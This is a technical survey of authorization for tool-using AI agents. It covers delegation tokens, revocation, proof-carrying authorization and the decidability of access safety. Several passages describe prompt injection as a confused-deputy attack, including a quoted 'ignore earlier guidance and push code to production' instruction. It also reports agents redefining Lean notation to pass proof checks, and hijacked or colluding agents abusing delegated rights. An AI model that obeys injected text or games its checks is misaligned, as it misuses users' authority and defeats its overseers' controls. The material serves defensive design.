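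The tolerable delay in revocation depends on the action. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026), a design for US federal agencies, sorts tools by risk. A high-risk tool checks with a central service before every call, so it stops as soon as that service receives the revocation. With a medium-risk tool, the agent checks at fixed intervals and may keep using the tool for up to one interval after the revocation. Low-risk tools only leave records for a later audit. The medium setting seems weakest against a hijacked agent, unless software outside the agent's control makes the check.

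Ibrahim and Li keep the delegations themselves in a central database, where deleting one takes effect at the next check, but this doesn't necessarily end the agent's permission. If Bob may also read the report and has delegated to the second agent, the agent can still read it on Bob's authority. Ibrahim and Li therefore prove that an agent loses access when no valid chain of delegations remains.

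### The confused deputy

In 1988, Norm Hardy described a compiler that kept usage statistics in a system directory and so had permission to write there. The directory also held the billing records. A user without permission to write to the billing file asked the compiler to save its debugging output under that file's name. Because the compiler had permission, it wrote the output there and destroyed the billing records. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, one that someone induces to misuse authority it holds for another purpose.

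Every permission in this story was valid, but the compiler got its authority from one source and its instructions from another, and nothing connected the two. A capability connects them because it both identifies a file and conveys the right to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user who had no capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

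In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy problem, in which untrusted content causes an agent to misuse the user's authority. They point out that an agent needs permission to read a mailbox, but attackers can write the text it finds there. They therefore propose keeping two separate graphs, one of who delegated authority to whom and one of where each piece of content came from, and checking both whenever the agent calls a tool.

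Suppose Dana has also authorized the assistant to update the payroll file, and an email in Dana's inbox contains instructions to send that file to a stranger. Capabilities alone don't help much here, because the email contains only a description of what to do, and the assistant chooses the matching capability from those it already holds.

Gallo (2026), in *Beyond Proof of Possession*, would make the decision depend on the history of the request as well as on what the agent holds. If Cᵢ is the authority available at step i of a task, each valid step must satisfy

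Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ

so a privilege that was missing at the start can't appear later. The same assistant with the same key could then edit the payroll file during the payroll job but not during the summary job. To rule out the misuse, Gallo adds, the system must intercept every action and must also know which request caused it. That is hard to determine with a language model, which reads Dana's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text. And an injected instruction can still misuse whatever authority belongs to the summary job itself.

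It therefore helps to give little authority to agents that read untrusted text. In an example from Ibrahim and Li, a design document contains an instruction to ignore earlier guidance and push code to production. The agent that reads the document only has permission to view it, so if it tries to push code, the check fails. However, a planning agent could still read this agent's report, be deceived by it, and delegate the push to a coding agent, and that chain of delegation would be valid.

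### What a delegation chain shows

Most websites that let outside applications access a user's account use OAuth, a standard that gives the application a limited token instead of the user's password. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth assumes that the user is present to consent and that there is only one step of delegation. Developers who use it unchanged for agents tend to let the agent replay the user's token or give it a broad, long-lasting key. With a replayed token, the mail service can't tell "the assistant for Dana" from Dana. As of April 2026, no widely deployed token format carried a delegation chain that a service could verify.

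*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends OAuth and its login layer, OpenID Connect, with separate tokens for the user and the agent. The user signs a third token that refers to both and states what the agent may do and until when. A service that checks all three can verify that a particular person authorized a particular agent within those limits. It can also find out what the agent is unable to do. South and colleagues imagine a medical portal that mistakes an agent for the physician whose login it uses and shows it a specialist's video. The agent can't process video, so it bases its diagnosis on the text alone. With this information, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

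Longer chains need a check at every step. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) requires services to validate the whole chain and check that nobody has passed on more authority than they held. In Prakash's tokens, each agent signs its own block, so the last service in the chain can see who delegated to whom and with what restrictions. It needs to contact only the host of the first signer's public key. In a test with a Gemini model, creating and checking tokens took 2.35 milliseconds of a task that lasted about 2.75 seconds.

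Each block must also give a reason for the delegation, such as a research query about climate policy. The verifier checks that the reason isn't blank but can't check that it's true. Prakash also ran 600 attacks, 100 of each of six types, and the tokens stopped them all. This shows that the software applies its rules, but repeating a fixed check 100 times adds little to running it once. None of the six types used a permitted tool for a harmful purpose, which Prakash leaves out of scope. When an agent finishes, it may sign a record of the result, but by default this is only the agent's own account of what it did.

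Ibrahim and Li's database stores the current relationships among people, agents, files and working sessions. They prove that the system lets an agent open a file only if some person may open it, an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent, and the agent has an active session in the right area. If Dana loses access to the report, the agents lose whatever access they had through Dana. With about 786,000 stored relationships, the median check took under 7 milliseconds, but a minority of slow checks made the average time roughly double that of the same system without agents.

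However, the "some person" in the theorem need not be the person whose job the agent is doing. If the assistant also works for Bob in the same area, it could open Bob's files while working for Dana, and the check would pass on Bob's authority. This is the confused deputy problem again, and it can occur even when the proof is correct. To prevent it, the check would have to identify the person behind the current task, as Gallo's histories do.

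After something has gone wrong, an investigator will want to know who produced an output and who asked for it. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) have the software that hosts each agent sign a record of every output. For the chain of requests, they compare designs in which only the receiving side signs each link with one in which both sides sign. Suppose the assistant and the second agent run at different companies, and a thief steals the signing key of the second agent's company. If only the receiving side signs, the thief can falsely record that the assistant requested work, and the record will pass. If both must sign, the record will fail because it lacks a signature from the assistant's company. In a small live trial, tasks took 813 milliseconds on average with the records and 771 without. The records show which company released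 which text and whether each company agreed to the link. They do not show whether the text was accurate or harmless, and the host will sign text even if an injected instruction shaped it.

All these schemes assume that nobody can forge a signature without the key. Prakash's tokens and Liu and Yu's records both use the Ed25519 signature method, which a large enough quantum computer could break. Liu and Yu note that their design would work equally well with another secure method.

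Even with all these records, a verifier couldn't determine whether the second agent's subtask serves Dana's purpose. South and colleagues separate limits on resources, such as files and tools, from limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report". Ordinary software can list resources and enforce limits on them, but tasks are too open-ended for that. The researchers recommend relying on resource limits and using plain-language task limits as a supplement.

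Patil tries to check the purpose too. A conventional program confirms that each agent passes on no more authority than it received. For purpose, the system combines a keyword filter with a language model that judges whether the subtask contradicts the original request. An off-the-shelf model caught 1.7% of malicious subtasks, and training it on 190 government examples raised this to 88.3%. The check caught only 3 of 23 carefully paraphrased attacks. Patil argues that no fixed procedure could judge purpose perfectly in unrestricted language, though the argument rests partly on an analogy with a theorem about computer programs and isn't a formal proof. An attacker who gets past this check still faces the limits on tools and types of output. In Dana's case, those limits could stop the second agent from accessing the payroll file, but not from writing a misleading summary.

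## How can a requester prove that its request is permitted?

The statements that Dana and the assistant sign are premises, and someone still has to find a proof that the request follows from them. Li and colleagues leave this to the service, which runs a Datalog program that always finishes. In a more expressive logic, there may be no algorithm that can decide in every case whether a request follows.

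In *Proof-carrying authentication*, Appel and Felten (1999) built a system on a logic of this kind and moved the search for a proof from the service to the requester. The requester sends the proof with its request, and the service only checks it. Researchers now call this scheme proof-carrying authorization (PCA).

### Who does the searching

Garg argues that a requester usually knows why its request is permitted. A file system might let Alice read a file because she is the administrator, because she owns the file, or because its owner gave her access. The monitor may have to try all three reasons, but Alice generally knows which one applies. Similarly, an assistant that has just received a credential from Dana generally knows that the credential is the reason to use.

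Appel and Felten used higher-order logic, which can generalize over properties and statements as well as individual things. An organization can define an operator such as "says" inside this logic, so the checker doesn't need new axioms for it. This let them implement several existing schemes, including SPKI, SDSI and X.509, in one system.

But the requester can't search all of higher-order logic for a proof either. In *Access Control for the Web via Proof-Carrying Authorization*, Bauer (2003) has the requester work in a small logic designed for one application, where the search is manageable, and send that logic's definitions along with the proof. The server needs only the shared higher-order logic to check the result, so it can handle requesters whose organizations use different logics.

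In Bauer's system for web pages, a request goes through four steps:

1. The server answers the browser with a challenge, which is the statement to prove.
2. A proxy, a helper program on the user's machine, fetches signed statements from "fact servers" and builds a proof.
3. The proxy sends the proof and the signed statements to the server.
4. The server checks the signatures and every inference, and delivers the page if they are all correct.

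The challenge doesn't have to be about the user's identity. Bauer points out that a policy could admit anyone who can present a proof of Fermat's last theorem.

### A proof that the assistant may write to Lee

Garg's introduction shows what the requester actually sends. It is a short expression called a proof term, which records every step of the argument. Suppose the mail service has one rule, p1, and Dana has signed one statement, p2:

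p1 : Mail says ∀x. ((Dana says maySend(x, Lee)) → maySend(x, Lee))

p2 : Dana says maySend(Assistant, Lee)

The symbol ∀x means "for every principal x". The service challenges the assistant to prove

Mail says maySend(Assistant, Lee)

and the assistant replies with this proof term:

⟨Mail⟩ let⟨Mail⟩ r = p1 in aff⟨Mail⟩ ((r Assistant) p2)

The table builds it up from the inside.

| Part of the term | What it shows | Rule |
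|---|---|---|
| r | For every x, if Dana says x may send to Lee, then x may | Use an available premise |
| r Assistant | If Dana says the assistant may send to Lee, then it may | Put a name in place of x |
| (r Assistant) p2 | The assistant may send to Lee | From "if A then B" and A, conclude B |
| aff⟨Mail⟩ (…) | The mail service affirms this | Every principal affirms what has a proof |
| let⟨Mail⟩ r = p1 in … | The same, now resting on p1 instead of r | Use the content of a principal's statement, but only to show what that principal affirms |
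| ⟨Mail⟩ … | The mail service says that the assistant may send to Lee | A principal says what it affirms |

The checker works in the opposite direction, from the outside in. Each kind of outermost symbol belongs to exactly one rule, so the checker can identify which rule the assistant used last and what remains to be checked. It never has to try alternative rules, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

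If the assistant wants to write to Bob instead, it can sign a statement p3, "Assistant says maySend(Assistant, Bob)", and try to open it with "let⟨Mail⟩ q = p3". The checker rejects this because the name in the brackets must match the principal who made the statement. Writing "let⟨Assistant⟩" makes the step valid, but it can only help prove that the assistant affirms something, and the challenge requires proof that the mail service does.

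### What an accepted proof establishes

When the checker accepts the term, the mail service knows that p1 and p2 together imply the statement in the challenge. It also needs evidence for the premises. The service knows its own policy, so p1 needs none, and Dana's digital signature supports p2. The guarantee therefore depends on several things that the proof itself can't establish:

- **The checker.** It must apply the rules correctly, and the service must then carry out the same request that it put in the challenge.
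- **The axioms and inference rules.** A bad combination, such as unit in classical logic, produces valid proofs of permissions that nobody intended.
- **The signing keys.** Anyone who gets hold of Dana's key can produce p2.
- **The stated policy.** Together, p1 and p2 let the assistant send Lee anything, at any time, as often as it likes.

Dana wanted a public summary sent once. An accepted proof of this challenge doesn't establish that the summary is public or that it is sent only once, because neither condition appears in the premises. Adding them requires a logic that can handle changing facts and permissions that run out.

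### Facts that change

Whether the summary carries a public label depends on the state of the system when the assistant sends it. Garg and Pfenning's *Stateful Authorization Logic* presents a logic called BL for such conditions. A BL proof can rely on the condition "this file is marked public", but the requester doesn't have to prove it, because the monitor checks the file's current label.

Their main example is a set of rules for US intelligence files. Someone may read a "working paper" if its owner allows it and the file became a working paper fewer than 90 days ago. The reader supplies the owner's signed permission. The monitor looks up the file's status, its owner and the date it became a working paper, then checks that the 90-day limit hasn't passed.

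BL also includes the formula "s @ [u₁, u₂]", which means that s holds from time u₁ to time u₂. This notation lets a rule involve several different times. Garg and Pfenning considered treating the clock as just another fact about the system, but the logic could then refer only to the current time.

Combining changing facts with intervals requires care. Garg and Pfenning reject the obvious reading of "the file is marked public @ [9:00, 12:00]", that the label stays in place all morning, because it allows policies that no monitor could enforce. At nine o'clock, the mail service cannot determine what the label will be at noon.

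### Permissions that run out

In ordinary logic, a proof can use a premise any number of times, so Dana's signature on p2 can be reused without limit. Linear logic treats premises as resources, and "A ⊸ B" means that one can use up an A to get a B. If A is Dana's permission for one message and B is the sending of a message, then a proof can get only one B from a single A.

This only limits what happens inside one proof. The assistant could still submit the same proof twice, so the service also needs a record of the credentials it has accepted. Researchers call credentials handled this way consumable. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) models such a record in Lean, a programming language for writing computer-checked proofs. Each approval has a unique number, and the list of used numbers only grows, so no approval can work twice. The model assumes an honest issuer, and it doesn't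 show that a real approval service correctly keeps its list or recovers from a crash.

*Agenra* (2026) uses a Lean program as the monitor. The program checks each tool call and uses up the approval before the tool runs. If the mail service then crashes, Lee may get no message, but a retry can't send another without a new approval. The monitor decides using functions whose properties the developers proved in advance, and the agent submits no proof.

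A retry can also turn one permission into two. Suppose Dana clicks "approve", the connection drops, and the software issues a second approval when it tries again. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) prevents this by recording each authorization under the exact action and the user's original confirmation. A retry then finds the existing record, even if it comes from a different agent or session.

In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) require a proof for the one-time permission. Their system may issue it only if a separate program can verify the reasoning behind the decision. They built a small version for money transfers and had 32 processes try to use the same permission at once. Exactly one succeeded in each of 100 trials. They regard this as evidence that the specification can run, not that it is ready for production.

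### Finding missing credentials

The assistant may not have everything it needs. Suppose Dana's statement covers only agents that the IT department has vetted. The assistant can work backwards from the challenge to Dana's statement, then to its vetting condition, and discover that it needs a signed statement from IT. It then has to find out where IT keeps such statements.

Bauer's proxy does this automatically, gathering facts as it tries to build the proof. Fetching facts over the network takes time, so the proxy keeps copies for later requests. Bauer, Schneider and Felten also let organizations hide parts of their policies from unauthorized clients, since a list of who may do what can be sensitive. A fact server can protect its facts the way a web server protects its pages, so a client may need one proof to obtain a premise for another.

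This makes failure hard to interpret. The assistant may lack permission, or it may have permission but be unable to find or read the statement that would prove it. The mail service blocks the request in both cases, which is safe but doesn't help Dana much.

### Proofs about what a program does

Proof-carrying authorization (PCA) took its division of labour from proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997. In proof-carrying code, a program comes with a proof that it obeys a safety rule, such as never accessing memory outside its own area. The recipient checks the proof before running the program.

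Proof-carrying code could show how the mail program behaves, for example that it never sends more than one message per request. The assistant's proof term shows only that Dana's statement and the mail service's rule allow the request, so neither proof can replace the other.

Maffeis, Abadi and colleagues combined the two ideas in Code-Carrying Authorization. The requester can supply code that makes part of the access decision, and the service checks that code with a type system before running it.

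### Attaching proofs to agents' actions

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the idea to individual tool calls. The people involved sign a contract with conditions that must hold at all times, such as a limit of 2,000 euros on travel spending. The signatures establish who agreed to what, so the agent's later proofs concern the effects of its actions, as in proof-carrying code.

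Each tool has a model D, where D(i, s, s′) means that using the tool with input i in state s could lead to state s′, during the call or at its end. If C is the condition in the contract, the agent must prove the following for every state s that is consistent with what it can see:

(∃s′. D(i, s, s′)) ∧ (∀s′. D(i, s, s′) → C(s′))

The first half requires the model to include at least one outcome for the call, and the second half requires every possible outcome to satisfy the contract C. Without the first half, a call that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, because it would have no outcomes that could violate C.

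This handles Dana's limit of one message fairly well. Suppose C allows at most one message, to Lee only, and the first attempt times out. The message may have gone through, and if it did, a second attempt would break the contract. There is no valid proof that a retry is permitted, so the system blocks it until the assistant can establish that the first message never left.

The world may also change while the agent works on its proof, so the agent has to prove that the call will still be safe after a stated number of further control steps by the system. If the agent takes longer than that, the proof expires.

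A fixed rule can be stricter than necessary. In Ciliberto and colleagues' example, limiting each of three hotel nights to 600 euros keeps the total under 2,000, but it also rules out one night at 900 and two at 500, which would cost 1,900. Their agent can book the 900-euro night if it proves that the booking stays within the total budget. They wrote their definitions and theorems in Lean, which checked the proofs. They haven't tested whether agents can find the necessary proofs in time, or what resources the search would take.

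Other proposals are less complete. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie and Rashi, 2026) describes a system for financial trading. A program turns each proposed trade into a mathematical statement, such as "its value is below 10% of the day's available capital", and Lean tries to prove it. The trading agent doesn't write the proof. Code and a demonstration are available, but use in real firms is still only planned. The paper's figure of 5 microseconds per check comes from Amazon's tests of its own policy language, Cedar, and doesn't measure this system.

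*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) offers a teaching sketch in Lean that checks one condition before each action and another afterwards. If the action is sending an email, the second check would come too late to prevent harm. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Fernández-Fernández, 2026) presents its proposed scheme as a hypothesis to test. Its working demonstration covers only parts of the scheme and uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it.

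Some authors use "proof" to mean a record rather than a logical derivation. The reference implementation in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) collects approvals, assumptions and results into a certificate for later review. In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026), several evaluators approve a structured description of an action before the system grants temporary authority for it. Both may be useful for audits, but an approval shows only that an evaluator agreed, whereas anyone can recheck a derivation.

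*Cognitive Admission Control* (He and Yu, 2026) requires evidence that an action is ready to carry out, for example that a backup database is up to date before it takes over. In 390 trials of the prototype, 120 actions went ahead and none caused harm of the kinds He and Yu modelled. They warn that a genuine sensor can still report a false value, which no signature would reveal.

### Can an untrusted agent write its own proofs?

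The checker rejects bad proofs, so it shouldn't matter who wrote a proof. Ciliberto and colleagues rely on this when they let an agent use any model to find its proofs. The argument is largely right, but an agent trying to cheat can target the statement, the checker or the premises instead.

An agent that supplies both the statement and the proof can change the statement. In Lean, it could redefine the notation so that a demanding condition becomes "True", and then prove that. Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents have already exploited a Lean submission system in this way, so in their design the monitor constructs the statement itself. Lean's comparator tool offers similar protection by checking that the statement a submission proves matches an independent copy and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.

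The checker can also have bugs, and Lean had two serious ones in July 2026. The release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describe a flaw that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It let a malicious program make Lean accept any theorem, unless the user checked the proof with the comparator tool. Days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, and Lean accepted it because of a second bug. The developers issued a fix within an hour of the formal report, according to an excerpt from the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* posted on the forum Tildes.

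Comparator gave no protection against the second bug. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have this bug, but *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that Kumar could write a single proof that exploited both this bug and a different one in nanoda. Using two checkers helps, but a capable adversary may get past both. The Lean Language Reference now includes "unaligned AI" among the high-risk cases that call for comparator and external checkers.

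Garg's logic has eight inference rules, so a checker for it is much easier to get right than one for Lean, which has to support nearly all of mathematics. It therefore makes sense to give agents the simplest logic that can express the policy.

Even a perfect checker doesn't help if the agent controls the premises. If the mail service accepts the assistant's word that a summary is public, a hijacked assistant can falsely sign that statement about a confidential summary and write a valid proof from it. The service would need to get the summary's label from someone else or look it up, as a monitor does in BL.

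The agent can also choose which valid proof to use. For example, it could use Bob's permission while working for Dana, which is the confused deputy problem again. The service can prevent this by naming Dana in the challenge, but only if it knows the agent is working for her.

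## When can a computer decide what a policy permits?

A service that accepts plain credentials has to search for a derivation itself, and its users need to know that the search will finish. A question is decidable if some algorithm always answers it correctly in finite time. Many questions about policies aren't decidable, and some decidable ones could take too long to answer in practice.

At every tool call, a monitor has to decide whether the action is allowed now, such as whether Dana's assistant may mail Lee given the policy and the credentials it has shown. Safety analysis is about whether the assistant could ever get permission to do something, such as mail Bob, after any series of changes that people and agents are free to make. Dana would want to know this before handing over any authority. The two questions sound alike but differ greatly in difficulty.

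### Deciding a request in the logics of "says"

The 1993 calculus that introduced "says", "quoting" and "for" is undecidable. Abadi and colleagues trace this to a classic problem about strings, which is that no algorithm can always tell whether a given set of replacement rules turns one string into another. The problem arises in the calculus because a principal such as "the second agent quoting the assistant quoting Dana" is a string of names, and assuming that two such principals are equal lets one replace the first string with the second wherever it occurs.

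The valid formulas are still recursively enumerable, meaning that a program can list them one by one. If a formula is valid, a search will eventually find it. If it isn't, the search may run forever, so a monitor would have to stop searching at some point and refuse the request.

Access decisions use only some of these formulas. If the store has a list of trusted principals, and each background assumption says that some compound principal speaks for a single named one, a computer can always decide whether to grant a request. The decision takes exponential time, however, so a small addition to the input can multiply the work. The difficulty comes from combining joint signatures with quoting. Either would be manageable alone, and quoting alone amounts to checking whether a sentence fits a grammar. Abadi and colleagues feared that their algorithms would be too slow in practice.

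They therefore restricted the problem further. Requests and list entries become chains of principals joined by "for", and each membership assumption relates one name to another. Suppose the store's list contains "VettedAgent for (Employee as Reader)" and a request arrives from "Assistant for (Dana as Reader)". The algorithm checks that:

1. both chains have the same length;
2. the memberships lead from Assistant to VettedAgent and from Dana to Employee;
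3. every role that Dana has adopted matches a role in the entry.

The store grants this request. A request from "Agent2 for Assistant for (Dana as Reader)" has three parts, so the store denies it unless the entry allows VettedAgent to repeat, which the notation supports. Abadi and colleagues proved that, for their standard mathematical model, this algorithm is sound (it grants only requests that follow from the list and the memberships) and complete (it grants all that do). A joint request can still expand into many chains, but they expected such requests to be rare, and their prototype seemed fast enough to be practical.

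ICL, the small intuitionistic logic of "says", is decidable. Garg and Abadi proved this by translating ICL into S4, a well-studied logic of necessity. The translation turns "A says s" into

□(A ∨ s)

where □ means "in every possible world that one can reach from here". They suggest reading the symbol A on its own as "A is unhappy", so that s holds in every reachable world where A is happy. A known procedure for S4 then decides ICL in polynomial space (PSPACE), which means that its memory use grows only as a fixed power of the formula's length. Its running time may still grow exponentially. No fundamentally better bound is likely, since plain intuitionistic logic is already as hard as any PSPACE problem.

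The same bound holds when Garg and Abadi add "speaks for", or when they add "and", "or" and "not" between principals. It holds even though "A speaks for B" amounts to a claim about every statement A could make. They proved that their axioms for "speaks for" have the same consequences as that broader definition, so the decision procedure misses none of them.

These logics leave out quoting, which made the older calculus undecidable. They also leave out "for every x", so the mail service would need a separate copy of its rule about every principal x for each principal, and would have to add a copy whenever an agent started a new helper.

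### When credentials are programs

PolicyMaker let policies and credentials be programs. Each program reads the approvals issued so far and may add its own. The checker has to find an order in which to run the programs, possibly repeating some, that ends with the policy approving the request. *Compliance Checking in the PolicyMaker Trust Management System*, by Blaze, Feigenbaum and Strauss, shows that this problem is undecidable for arbitrary programs, because no checker can always determine whether a single program will stop.

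Time limits make the problem decidable but not easy. Even if every program is fast, issues only a few kinds of approval, and can appear only in a short sequence, finding the right sequence is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Blaze and colleagues show this with a string puzzle. Each credential adds one piece of text to an upper row and another to a lower row, and the policy approves only if the two rows end up identical. The checker must find which pieces to use and in what order.

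Order stops mattering if the programs are monotonic, meaning that extra evidence never makes a program withdraw an approval. But the problem remains NP-hard if a program's time limit depends on the length of its input, because another program can keep adding approvals until the input is long enough to give the first program time for an exponentially long computation.

The version that PolicyMaker uses requires each program to be monotonic, to stay within limits on its running time and output, and to issue approvals only in its own name. The checker runs all n programs in turn, keeps every approval, and starts again. If each program can issue at most m different approvals, there are at most mn in total. Each useful round adds at least one, so mn rounds are enough. The total time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

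The checker can't confirm in advance that an arbitrary program is monotonic. It discards any program that it detects breaking the conditions, but otherwise the policy's author has to trust whoever wrote the credential. That seems a poor arrangement for credentials that agents write themselves. Blaze and colleagues mention the alternative of requiring a restricted format that makes monotonicity obvious, though this makes some policies much longer.

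### Why Datalog always finishes

Datalog is a restricted format of this kind. Its rules can't introduce new names, so they can derive only a finite number of facts. The program that let the second agent read the report has five principals and five role names. A fact such as "Agent2 is a member of Dana's helper role" combines two principals and a role name, so at most 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 such facts are possible, and the program must eventually run out of new ones to derive.

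The running time depends on how many ways a rule's variables can be filled in. With N names, a rule with v variables has N^v versions. In *Beyond Proof-of-compliance*, Li, Mitchell and Winsborough put the worst-case time at about M^(v+1) for a program of size M whose rules have at most v variables each. Rules in the RT languages need at most two, so the bound is about M³. An agent that creates a thousand files or signs a thousand delegations makes the program larger, but it can't stop the program from finishing. A policy author should check the number of variables per rule, because it sets the exponent.

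### Could a right ever spread?

The answer to Saltzer and Schroeder's question of whether O'Hara could ever read file X depends on future policies as well as the present one. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) stated this kind of question precisely in *Protection in Operating Systems* and proved that no algorithm can answer it in general.

Their model records permissions in an access matrix. Each row is a subject, such as a user or a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. (Subjects also count as objects.) A cell lists the rights that its subject has over its object. A protection system is a fixed set of commands that change the matrix. Each command may first test whether certain rights are present, and then carries out a fixed sequence of steps. There are six kinds of step: enter or delete a right, create or destroy a subject, and create or destroy an object. For example,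 one command lets an owner share a file:

```
confer_read(owner, friend, file)
  if own in (owner, file)
  then enter read into (friend, file)
```

A right leaks when a command enters it into a cell that didn't contain it. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak that right. A leak isn't necessarily bad, since sharing is often legitimate. Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether it is safe. Otherwise, the matrix would count as unsafe whenever an owner could share a file, even if the owner never would.

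The theorem states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every protection system, starting matrix and right, whether the matrix is safe for that right. The proof uses permissions to simulate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can carry out any algorithm. The machine has a finite set of states and a tape divided into cells. At each step it reads one cell, writes a symbol there, moves one cell left or right, and may change state. No algorithm can tell for every such machine whether it will eventually reach its final state.

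To imitate the machine, let each subject stand for a tape cell. Each subject "owns" the next one, which keeps the cells in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is reading that cell, the machine's state. Suppose the tape reads W, X, Y, Z and the machine is in state q at the second cell:

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **s₁** | W | own | | |
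| **s₂** | | X, q | own | |
| **s₃** | | | Y | own |
| **s₄** | | | | Z, end |

Suppose the machine has the instruction "in state q, reading X, write Y, move left and enter state p". The matching command takes two subjects and checks that the first owns the second and that the second holds the rights q and X over itself. If so, the command removes the second subject's right q over itself, replaces its X with Y, and gives the first subject the right p over itself.

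Applying this command to s₁ and s₂ leaves s₁ with W and p, and s₂ with Y. If the machine moves right from the last cell, another command creates a new subject, gives it a blank symbol and moves the "end" marker to it. At most one command applies at every stage, so the changes to the matrix match the machine's steps exactly. The right named after the final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety would therefore also decide whether Turing machines reach their final states, which no algorithm can do.

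Safety can be undecidable even when the set of commands is fixed in advance. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine, so Harrison and colleagues could describe a single protection system whose safety no algorithm can decide for all starting matrices. UC Davis' *April 7, 2017 Outline* (2017) notes that the unsafe systems are recursively enumerable, so a program that tries ever longer sequences of commands will find a leak if one exists, but it can never confirm that none exists.

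It can still be possible to prove that a particular system is safe, despite the theorem. Harrison and colleagues compare the theorem with a result about grammars. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, yet people can prove that the grammar of a particular programming language is unambiguous. Dana's organization could likewise try to prove its own store safe, or choose a store whose rules belong to an easier class.

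### Which restrictions make safety decidable

Safety is undecidable partly because commands can create new subjects and objects. Without such commands, the matrix has a fixed size and a finite number of possible contents. But even ten subjects, twenty objects and five rights give 1,000 possible entries, each present or absent, and so 2^1000 possible matrices. Harrison and colleagues show that safety without creation is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that need only polynomial memory. Real computers have limited storage, which makes safety decidable for them in principle, but the answer may take too long to compute to be useful.

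Safety is also decidable if each command carries out only one step. A command can then create a file or hand out a right, but not both, so newly created things are nearly useless for spreading rights. For one fixed set of commands, deciding safety takes time polynomial in the size of the matrix. If the commands are part of the input, finding a leak is NP-complete, which means it is NP-hard but a leak can be checked quickly once found. Harrison and colleagues admitted that this class was too limited to be realistic. For example, a single command could not let an agent create a draft and become its owner, because that takes two steps.

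Almost thirty years later, Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found an error in the proof for one-step commands, which several textbooks had copied. The proof ignored deletions on the assumption that removing a right can't help anyone gain one. But under the 1976 definition, if someone deletes Dana's right to read the report and then restores it, the restoration counts as a leak. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof, so the result still holds. They also argue that the definition should compare each cell with the starting matrix, which is closer to what a user wants to know, and show that safety is undecidable under that definition too.

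Safety remains undecidable even if no command deletes or destroys anything and each command tests at most two rights, according to Purdue University's *Safety Analysis in HRU*. UC Davis lists the problem without deletion as decidable if each command tests only one right. But an ordinary rule may need two tests, such as "The assistant may share a file with an agent if the assistant owns the file and IT has vetted the agent." A particular system with such rules may be easy to analyse, but no single method works for all of these systems.

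The take-grant model avoids the problem by fixing the rules for passing rights. Jones, Lipton and Snyder developed it in the same year, as Blaze and colleagues recount. It represents permissions as a graph, where an arrow from one node to another carries the rights that the first has over the second. Two of those rights are special:

- **Take:** if A can take from B, then A can acquire any right that B has.
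- **Grant:** if A can grant to B, then A can give B any right that A has.

Subjects can also create new nodes and give up their own rights. An algorithm can search the graph and decide, in time proportional to its size, whether one node could ever acquire a given right over another.

Creating a new object can still let authority flow in an unexpected direction here. Suppose the assistant can take rights from the second agent and can read the report, while the second agent has no rights over the assistant. The second agent can still gain the right to read the report if the assistant helps. It first creates a shared folder, keeping take and grant rights over it. The assistant takes the grant right over the folder from the second agent and uses it to give the folder the right to read the report. The second agent then takes that right from the folder. This works only if both agents cooperate,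 but an analysis of untrusted agents has to assume that they might, for instance because the same injected text has reached both.

### Fixing who may change which roles

Li and colleagues bring safety analysis to trust management by asking who controls each part of the policy. The store controls its own roles, but outsiders can sign new statements about theirs. The analysis therefore starts with a list of roles that can't grow, because nobody will add statements defining them, and a list of roles that can't shrink, because nobody will remove such statements. Every other role may change in any way.

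In the project-report policy, Store.reader consists of everyone in both Store.delegate and IT.vetted, and a delegate is any helper of an owner. Dana is the only owner and accepts whatever helpers the assistant names. So far the assistant has named only the second agent, which the IT department has vetted.

Suppose the roles of the store and the IT department can neither grow nor shrink, while Dana and the assistant may sign or withdraw any statements they like. We want to know whether a stranger could ever read the report. In RT, adding statements can only add members, so it is enough to check the case where Dana and the assistant have signed every statement they can. That case would contain infinitely many statements, so Li and colleagues use one placeholder to represent everyone the policy doesn't mention. The assistant could name anyone as a helper, so the placeholder becomes a helper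 and then a delegate, but it doesn't become a reader because it isn't vetted. Only the second agent could ever read the report, whatever the assistant does.

If the IT department may vet new agents, the placeholder can be accepted as a reader, which means any principal could become one. To find out whether the second agent will always have access, the analysis goes to the opposite extreme and removes every statement that someone is allowed to withdraw. This removes the assistant's statement naming the second agent, so that agent could lose access. Both analyses are ordinary Datalog programs and take time at most proportional to the cube of the policy's size.

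These answers are useful but limited, since nobody knows which agents the IT department will vet next year. Dana would probably rather ask whether every reader will always be a vetted agent, whichever agents are vetted. Li and colleagues call this a containment question. Here the answer is yes, because the store's only rule for readers requires vetting, and the store has promised not to add another.

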